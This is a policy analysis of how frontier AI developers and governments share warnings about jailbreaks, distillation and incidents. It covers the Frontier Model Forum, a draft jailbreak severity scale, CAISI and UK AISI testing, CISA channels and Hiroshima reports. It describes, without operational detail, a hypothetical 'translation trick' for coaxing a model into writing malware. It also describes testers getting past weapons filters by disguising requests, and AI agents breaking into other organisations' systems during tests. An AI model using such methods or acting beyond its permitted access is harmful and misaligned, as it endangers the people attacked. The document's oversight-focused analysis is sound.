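Bloomberg relied mostly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. OpenAI's confirmation that it shares information on a specific subject through the FMF is better evidence than anything the FMF has published about its own results, but OpenAI did not confirm that any particular warning was shared.

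Whether the effort counts as safety work depends on what happens to the copies. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. He warned that a foreign rival could advance faster and give state-linked hackers better tools, and that if the copier releases its model openly, criminals can use it with no company monitoring them. Both are real dangers when the copied model is good at, for example, finding flaws in software. The FMF's threats category covers "unauthorized access", which describes copying through fake accounts reasonably well.

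The companies also have a clear commercial motive. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year. In a memo to Congress, which it cited when confirming its role, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. That complaint is about lost investment and would apply even if the copy were perfectly safe. The Hindustan Times article adds that the three companies had not yet shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

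The effort serves both public safety and the companies' commercial interests, and in most cases nobody can separate the two, because blocking an account protects the public and the company's revenue at once. The safety argument is strong when the teacher model has a capability of concern, the student model inherits it, and the copier releases the student without good safeguards of its own. If any of these conditions is missing, the effort mainly serves the commercial interest. For example, a student model that has learned to write better marketing copy threatens only the teacher's developer's sales.

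For judging the sharing pledges, it matters more that the companies risk little by sharing this kind of information. Each of the three gains from a warning about a copier, and any harm falls on a competitor outside the group. A company could hurt itself, however, by telling rivals that its own model can help with a pathogen or that its filter has been failing since February. A company that readily shares information about distillation may not share those things.

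In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting its model's capabilities. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, so it has made the same loose promise to share information as Anthropic. Some signatories are therefore sharing information about how to guard against extraction by another signatory. The Seoul text doesn't forbid this, but such sharing makes it hard to imagine a single channel that all 20 companies would trust.

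This sharing remains limited even among the three American firms because, according to Bloomberg's sources, they are unsure how much information they can exchange under antitrust guidance.

### How many signatories the channel reaches

The Frontier Model Forum names six firms in its pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six, counting Google DeepMind as Google, signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

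| Group of signatories | Companies | In the FMF pilot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First White House group, July 2023 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| All White House signatories | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| All Seoul signatories | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Signed both | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Signed either | 26 | 6 | 23% |

The pilot includes every company in the first White House group except Inflection. Fewer than one in four of the companies that made one or both promises take part, and the other 20 include every signatory headquartered outside the United States.

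These percentages understate how much relevant information the channel could carry, because a few companies hold most of it. If companies were weighted by the strength of their models, the six would cover far more than 23 per cent, but not everything, because xAI, Mistral and Zhipu also develop general-purpose models.

A company can stay out of the FMF without breaking any promise, because the ten White House signatories outside the pilot may have joined another forum and the Seoul text doesn't require companies to join one. But the FMF's results don't show whether IBM or Nvidia kept its promises.

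### The case for keeping it small

The FMF calls the scope of the agreement "deliberately narrow". It argues that a focused agreement brings together the teams that fix the problems. Under a vague one, it says, members receive too many reports without context, and urgent information reaches nobody because no one is responsible for receiving it. The FMF adds that sharing depends on trust, which companies quickly lose if they fear that their disclosures will drive away customers or attract regulators. Channels for more ordinary AI problems already exist.

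This is a good reason to limit the subjects of warnings, but a much weaker reason to limit who receives them. The translation trick is as relevant to Mistral as to Meta, and sending it to Mistral would not give anyone else more to read.

Leaving companies out can harm the public. Suppose Company A had shared the trick through the FMF channel in March and all six members had blocked it by April. In June, after all six services refused him, the criminal would have moved to a seventh whose developer had never heard of the trick, and the hospital would have been no better off. Protecting the six members' models is worthwhile, but an attacker who needs only one weak model will find it more easily if its developer is the last to hear.

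The Forum still has reasons to be careful about adding members. Each new recipient makes a leak of a jailbreak repository more likely, and a leak would help attackers everywhere. Some companies may lack the staff to protect the repository or use it. Members are also unlikely to tell a company they suspect of distillation how they detect it. These concerns justify conditions on entry or less detailed warnings for outsiders, and may justify excluding a few companies, but they don't justify leaving out a developer merely because it isn't a member.

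The FMF seems to accept this, at least in principle. In 2025 it described the members-only limit as applying "at this stage", and in February 2026 it announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and in June Meserole listed the same six members. *FMF Information Sharing*, the FMF's page for news about the agreement, mentioned no new participant that month. Later news coverage shows no sign that the pilot with non-members has begun, although the FMF could have started it quietly.

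### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum has a small formal role in responding to incidents. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, it stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Members could have used the Forum's private channel to warn one another, but no public account shows whether they did.

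What the FMF has visibly produced since then is a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, the scale resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws. It applies to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A rater gives each one a score from zero to three on four questions:

- Capability gain: how much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
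- Capability scope: does the jailbreak work for one narrow task, or across unrelated kinds of attack?
- Ease of deployment: does it take an expert to steer it, or can a novice run it almost automatically?
- Ease of discovery: must an attacker spend heavily or have special access to find it, or can anyone look it up?

The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain carries the most weight, because a jailbreak that yields only what an attacker could get elsewhere hardly matters, however easy it is. What attackers can get elsewhere grows as models and tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores two this year may score zero in 2028.

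In March, the translation trick might score fairly low on ease of deployment, since somebody has to break up the request by hand, and low on discovery if only skilled testers have found it. Once the method circulates on a criminal forum, its discovery score rises to three, although the jailbreak hasn't changed. At present, when one company calls a jailbreak "serious", its competitors have to guess what the company means. With a common scale, Company B could quickly see that a warning it had set aside in April needed attention in May.

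The FMF is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Anthropic had earlier published a similar draft, developed with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted defenders access to Anthropic's strongest cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware found the two drafts strikingly alike but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the FMF's version. The scale would make warnings easier to sort but would not oblige anyone to send them. Because it rates methods that people use to defeat safeguards, it would also be of little use when an agent breaks into another company's systems without any jailbreak.

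### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the six FMF members (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are working to create another body. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

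The planned standards authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but that version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. It adds that nobody has yet set out the new body's enforcement powers.

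*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller retelling of The Information's story. The Authority would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors and set norms for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how the companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises.

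Those last two tasks bear directly on the sharing pledges, because an industry standard could supply the definition of an incident, the deadline and the named recipient that the pledges lack. It could also define what a company must do to "work toward information sharing". The weakness is that the companies that made the promises would be deciding afterwards what they had promised. But outsiders could check compliance with even a lenient definition more easily than with the current pledges.

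The Authority might start with narrower coverage than the FMF. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first round of evaluations, and that the organisers have not yet decided who can join. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to competitors. Cohere's chief executive has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He was criticising the large labs' role in writing the rules, not the FMF's sharing agreement, which does not include Cohere.

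A new body could also divide the work in unhelpful ways. In June, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because that would be faster than building institutions from scratch. He was speaking for one of those channels, so he had an interest in the advice, but it has some force. If Company A had to notify the Authority of the hospital attack while the FMF handled the jailbreak behind it, someone would have to connect the two. According to 李, a person who had been involved in the FMF's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern, and that this may not solve the problem.

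The signatories of the White House accord have agreed on dates for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The last date is 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no date for the companies to share anything with one another.

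## Sharing with governments

A company that tells its competitors nothing may still tell a government a great deal. Company A could have taken the translation trick to several public bodies in March. These are the main channels, one of which has closed:

| Channel | Who receives the information | Legal basis | What outsiders know has passed | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting under the 2023 US executive order | US Commerce Department | Defense Production Act; compulsory until January 2025 | A pilot survey took place; answers unpublished | The department |
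| US testing agreements | CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Models before release; weaknesses that testers found | CAISI and the companies |
| UK testing arrangements | UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | The same | UK AISI and the companies |
| AI playbook of the US cybersecurity agency | The agency and its partners | Voluntary, with protection under a 2015 law | No identifiable report | Nobody |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | A recommendation in a government plan | Nothing | n/a |
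| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | US Treasury, cybersecurity agency and Pentagon | 2026 executive order; voluntary for companies | No identifiable report | Nobody |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | Parallel announcements, no treaty | No alert | n/a |

### Reporting under the 2023 executive order

The largest American developers had a legal duty to report to the federal government for less than 15 months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same day the G7 published the Hiroshima code. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence.

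The duty applied to any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies above the threshold had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the work from intruders
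- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to disclose where these were and how powerful they were.

Until NIST finished its testing guidance, the third item covered tests that a company had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and finding and exploiting software flaws. If Company A's model had been above the threshold, the company's March finding that the model would write working malware would probably have been included. The hospital attack in June would not have been included, because the order covered tests and security measures and had no category for incidents.

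Outsiders know little about what the government collected. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using these powers to compel developers to hand over safety test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey that year, and in September it proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It did not publish the answers to its survey, and the Defense Production Act restricts the release of confidential business information that officials gather under it.

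President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. That ended the instruction to collect reports, which the draft rule was meant to implement. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could impose a similar duty. But since the revocation, no general federal rule has required frontier developers to report their red-team results, and officials have had to rely mostly on what companies agree to show them.

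### The US testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. According to the announcement, the testing builds on the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, so the memoranda are good evidence that both companies did "engage closely with governments". FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* judged that the memoranda went deeper than the commitments because they let officials review the models themselves.

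The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 but kept its core tasks, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the two earlier ones. xAI's agreement goes further than any pledge the company had made. The two announcements name five developers in all, but not Amazon or Meta, which both take part in the FMF's sharing agreement.

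By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most documents about its agreements still call it CAISI.

Developers can share information with governments by giving them models to test, and the version that officials receive can reveal more than the public one. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide models with some or all of the safeguards removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. A company that deals only with CAISI may therefore be sharing information with several parts of the government.

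CAISI says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. This gives some confirmation from the recipient that models arrived. But the total doesn't show which company supplied which model, or whether it did so early enough for the findings to matter. A published assessment doesn't prove that the developer cooperated, either. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, made by the Seoul signatory Zhipu (now Z.ai), but it could have done so without Zhipu's help because anyone can download the model's weights.

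Even with these agreements, the government might not have learned of the translation trick. Company A could give CAISI its model in January, get a good result, discover the trick in March and not report it. NIST writes that the agreements "support information-sharing", but its announcements don't mention any duty to report what a company finds in its own tests.

A newer arrangement may fill this gap. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 called for a system through which companies submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The White House has not published the resulting August framework, so outsiders can't check whether it covers anything beyond the models themselves.

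### UK AISI and the findings that both sides confirm

UK AISI also depends on agreements with companies, because no British law obliges a developer to give it a model or a report. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's release in June 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and according to Anthropic the British institute then shared its results with the American one. That November the two institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of the model, and in December they published another on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. These reports are much better evidence than CAISI's total, because they name the company, the model and the recipients, and the companies agree that the tests took place.

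The fullest public account of the testers' findings dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their systems. CAISI also published a notice about the work. The American testers had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with another technique could have taken over the agent's session and acted as the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

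Anthropic gave both teams early versions of the filters it uses to block help with weapons. The testers got past them in several ways, including by disguising harmful requests. One of their jailbreaks worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned part of its defences instead of fixing that one flaw.

This is strong evidence that the channel works, because the findings led to repairs and both sides acknowledge the testing. But the most useful knowledge went from the governments to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic shared access and some inside knowledge of how their safeguards worked, at the risk that testers would find something embarrassing. This does not show that either company would volunteer a serious problem its own staff had found. Public examples of a developer doing that, with confirmation from an institute, are much harder to find.

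### The cybersecurity agency's playbook

An obvious place for Company A to report the attack on the hospital would have been the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs this partnership, in which federal agencies, companies and foreign governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks. On 14 January 2025, CISA released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems (CISA, 2025). The playbook also describes what the agency does with reports and the available legal protections, which come mainly from a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information.

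The 33-page playbook contains a checklist of what to send, according to *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025). A company should describe the incident or vulnerability, how it was discovered, and which AI systems and users it affected. The company can send this information to an email address in the playbook. About 150 specialists from government and industry helped develop the playbook, partly through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an attack.

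By January 2025, American companies had a named recipient for their reports, an address to send them to and a list of what to include, none of which appear in the White House, Hiroshima or Seoul texts. A developer could show it was keeping its pledge by sending a report and publishing the date, and CISA could confirm receipt. No company or official has publicly identified an AI report sent through this channel, but there may have been many, since victims and companies usually want such reports to stay private.

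The channel also covers only cybersecurity. If Company A discovered that its model gave real help with a pathogen, CAISI would be a more natural recipient, because its remit includes biosecurity.

### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. It assigned the task to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre was meant to promote sharing threat information about AI security. It would mainly serve critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and power companies. If the centre had been working, the hospital might have heard about the translation trick in April and watched for the malware it produces.

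The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described its development as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. A developer therefore can't cite the centre as evidence that it keeps its pledge, or be blamed for not using it.

One disagreement is over whether to create a new body at all. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, welcomed the plan's attention to threat sharing but wanted existing centres to do the job. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but a hospital that already reads warnings from the health sector's centre is more likely to notice one about AI there than in a separate feed.

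A lack of legal protection could also discourage sharing. The Department of Homeland Security recently replaced the council where infrastructure companies discussed threats with officials. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the old council's liability protections for participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. If the AI-ISAC opened on similar terms, company lawyers would probably advise staff to share little.

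The government moved much faster on a narrower problem, software flaws. The executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a clearinghouse for them, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. New AI models find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste time on the same flaw. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws to repair first. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes how Gold Eagle feeds valid reports into the system CISA already uses to disclose software flaws.

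AI developers can join Gold Eagle voluntarily, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies thinking of joining to consider how it handles liability and confidentiality. Gold Eagle would take a report that Company A's model had found a vulnerability in the hospital's records software. It is hard to see where a report of the translation trick would fit, because the trick is a weakness in the model itself. A developer's use of Gold Eagle would therefore be weak evidence about the sharing pledges, even if outsiders could confirm it. At the launch, the White House declined to name the companies taking part.

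### Which governments count as home governments

The Seoul text expects companies to give trusted actors, including their home governments, the details that they can't publish. Only six governments are home to any of the 20 signatories:

| Home government | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 11 |
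| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 |
| France | Mistral | 1 |

Every other government, including those of Britain, Germany, India and Japan, depends on a company counting it as a trusted actor. People in all these countries use the signatories' models, and criminals can use those models against anyone. Suppose that Company A is American and the hospital is in Melbourne. Company A could brief CAISI fully, tell Australia nothing and still have a good case that it met the Seoul expectation. Harm abroad is a real possibility, since an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in 2026.

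The Seoul text doesn't ask the home government to pass the warning on. Whether it can depends on the law and on what the company agreed to. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, so CAISI would often need Company A's permission before sending technical details to Canberra. Classified findings can go only to governments with the right security arrangements. CAISI could still give a general warning that many models will write malware if a user disguises the request as translation exercises, since that reveals almost nothing about Company A's business.

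The American and British institutes have the best-documented exchange. They signed a partnership in April 2024 that allowed them to test models together, and within a few months the British institute had shared its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results with the American one. The case shows how much depends on the developer, because Anthropic chose both to give the British institute the model and to announce that the American institute had the results.

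A wider network of AI safety institutes has existed since November 2024. Its founding members included Australia, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, and China did not join. Its published work is mostly about how to test models, and it has not described any procedure for passing one company's confidential findings to all the members.

CAISI also has a reason to be selective. Part of its job is to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it may hesitate to send a foreign regulator evidence that an American model is unsafe. But its cooperation with UK AISI suggests that it will share with a close ally that tests models and doesn't regulate them.

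### The US-China incident channel

Among the signatories' home governments, those of the United States and China are the furthest apart, and the two countries are home to 14 of the 20 Seoul signatories. Their officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in California, and met again in Switzerland the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four people who attended the Swiss meeting, that the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency channel came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed both governments.

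On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or names an office that would answer.

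The two governments revealed little more before their leaders met again. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

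Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters account of his remarks, published as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. As of late November 2026, the channel is an agreed plan, and there is no public sign that it is open or has carried an alert.

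Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree somewhat about which incidents should activate the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would look for grave damage to people or the economy, for example if an AI system set off a cyberattack by accident and a hospital had to close. Company A's case is harder to classify because a criminal attacked a hospital on purpose. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would count deliberate attacks with AI as a second type of incident, alongside accidents and unexpected behaviour in research. If the two governments accept only accidents, a Chinese hospital could lose its records in a deliberate attack that used an American model without triggering an alert.

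Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal requirement, and the state laws on incident reporting were not written to provide information for sharing with other governments. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the president's new Super Intelligence Force is chartered to consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The group has 120 days to report. For now, Beijing would hear about the translation trick through the diplomatic channel only if Company A had first chosen to tell Washington.

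## Public reports: the Hiroshima questionnaire and company threat reports

Developers can also share information by publishing it. They describe how they handle incidents in general in their answers to an official questionnaire about the Hiroshima code, and they issue threat reports about particular people who misused their models. Anyone can read the answers and the reports, so they are the easiest part of the sharing record to check.

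### How the questionnaire works

When the G7 issued the Hiroshima code in October 2023, it had no way of finding out whether anyone followed it. In 2024 it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, for help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 questions in seven sections. Companies answer online, mostly in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers under their names. The OECD expects the form to take three to four hours. The OECD makes organisations responsible for the accuracy of their answers and tells them to leave out confidential or proprietary data.

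Several questions bear on the sharing pledges:

- Does the organisation use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks? (yes or no)
- Can outsiders report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities to it?
- How does it share the results of its risk evaluations with governments, other organisations, academia and civil society?
- Does it keep records of what it did about reported incidents?
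- How does it share information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse?
- Does it share information about incidents with others, and does it report them publicly?

The last two questions are more direct than action 4 of the code, which mentions incidents only in its heading. But all the questions are about the company's practices, so it doesn't have to report how many incidents it had, when they happened or whom it told. A month after the attack on the hospital, Company A could truthfully write that it logs incidents, reviews them and shares lessons through an industry forum where appropriate. It wouldn't have to mention the hospital, and the instruction to omit confidential data would give it a reason not to.

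### Who answered

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, a page by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's analysis that September, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covered 20 organisations. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now puts the first round at 25 reports and says the 2025 analysis covered all of them, which doesn't match the 20 organisations in the analysis itself.

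*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in January 2026, lists 24 of these organisations (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). Only six of the 26 companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments are on the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Meta, xAI and Mistral are missing, as is Inflection, which had publicly welcomed the code in 2023. Nine of the 24 are Japanese, many of them telecoms and technology firms. The list also includes a South Korean preparatory school and a few tiny consultancies.

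Some organisations did not submit a report because they were not eligible. The first round was open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues list the United Arab Emirates among the countries that did not qualify, which rules out two Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Meta was eligible but did not submit a report.

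Taking part proves little about the other pledges either. The OECD warns that participation does not constitute compliance with any other framework.

### What four developers wrote

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it shares information through "multiple channels, depending on severity and stakeholder needs". It lists direct contact with customers and partners, coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities, and occasional blog posts. It also says it shares information with industry groups, civil society and research forums "when appropriate". Elsewhere in the form, OpenAI reports sharing certain insights about misuse with industry peers and relevant authorities. It also reports sharing what it learned from spear phishing attempts (fraudulent messages aimed at particular people) with other AI labs, which it does not name.

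Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the company's website. On incidents, it adds that "we have signed an agreement designed to facilitate information-sharing" and names the FMF. That sentence is more useful than OpenAI's longer answer because it identifies a channel readers can look up.

OpenAI had joined the same agreement a month earlier, but its answers to the two questions on sharing incidents do not mention it. Both omissions and confident answers on this form are therefore weak evidence of whether a company shares information.

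Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission also cites the FMF agreement, in almost the same words as Anthropic's, so both companies may have copied a common text. It gives another example of sharing, the information Google provided to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks developers by how much they disclose. For public incident reports, Google points to its blog and to Google Cloud Service Health, a page that tells customers about disruptions to its cloud services. Such disruptions are incidents, but not the kind governments meant when they asked for warnings about dangerous capabilities.

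Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the longest of the 24, at 60 pages compared with Anthropic's ten. It describes in some detail how Microsoft handles concerns from outside researchers. A researcher submits a concern through a portal, and expert teams assess it. If it is serious, response specialists coordinate the repair, and staff typically review the case afterwards to improve the system. Microsoft would handle a message about the translation trick this way. But this part of the process is mostly incident response rather than sharing.

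OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations. These answers don't confirm that any of the three received a report from another organisation, because a company could answer yes if it used only its own reports or read about other companies' incidents in the newspaper. The form has no question about who sent the reports or how many the company received.

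### What the Brookings study found

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 submissions, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public-interest groups. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey doesn't represent the AI industry as a whole. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower among people outside those networks.

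The study's main criticism is that the answers are hard to compare. The OECD set no page limit or fixed format. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems into use. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI shares more than Google has to compare two free-form answers that cover slightly different things.

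The reports are even harder to verify, because most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, and they rarely gave figures to support their claims. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask only whether an organisation does something, without asking for details. The study also found that developers of the large general-purpose models may give less detail than smaller companies, because they can refer readers to documents they have already published. This is despite having the staff to answer fully and facing the most public scrutiny.

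If Company A answers by linking to a web page and later rewrites the page, nobody can tell from the form what it claimed in April 2025. Writing the answer into the form preserves the original claim and its date.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study was published. The study's criticism of large developers is more credible because it goes against those donors' interests. Its praise for the framework as a significant advance deserves a little more caution.

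The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* was more favourable, concluding from the first 19 reports that incident management was "becoming increasingly transparent", since several companies published updates and took part in threat-sharing schemes. One round of reports can't show a trend, and the companies were describing themselves. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* later noted a greater willingness to share lessons from failures. That may be true, but companies were not asked to report failures on the form, so the claim rests on what they say they are willing to do.

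Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what it found. They also suggest that a major incident could trigger an update. Company A would then have to revise its answers after June. Competitors would learn more from even one sentence, such as "we changed our filter after an attack on a health provider", than from any of the general descriptions in the first round.

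### Version 2.0

The OECD has since revised the questionnaire, with help from an informal task force that included Microsoft, according to IT Brief Australia. The new version is meant for model developers, companies that build applications on other developers' models, and companies that only use them. IT-Online reported at the launch that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. The OECD will use the reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

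The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces many of the essay questions with checkboxes, which should make answers easier to compare. On sharing, it asks whether a company has ways to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities from third parties, to share such reports with them, or both, with "receiving only" and "sharing only" as separate answers. This is an improvement because, under the first version, a company that received reports but shared none could obscure that by writing about collaboration in general terms.

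A company that has such arrangements then marks which groups can use them, such as public authorities, industry forums, researchers and customers, and whether their access is permanent or depends on the case. It also ticks how it shares information (publicly, through confidential partnerships or by reporting to regulators) and describes what type of information it shares. In answer to another question, it explains how it uses incident reports after a model's release, including reports from other organisations, to spot new problems and take corrective action.

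Company A could tick "information-sharing partnerships" and write that it shares jailbreaks with other developers. If Company B knew it had received none, it could dispute that specific claim. But even the new sharing questions cover types of information, not individual items or dates, so Company A could give the same answers whether it had sent the translation trick in March or withheld it.

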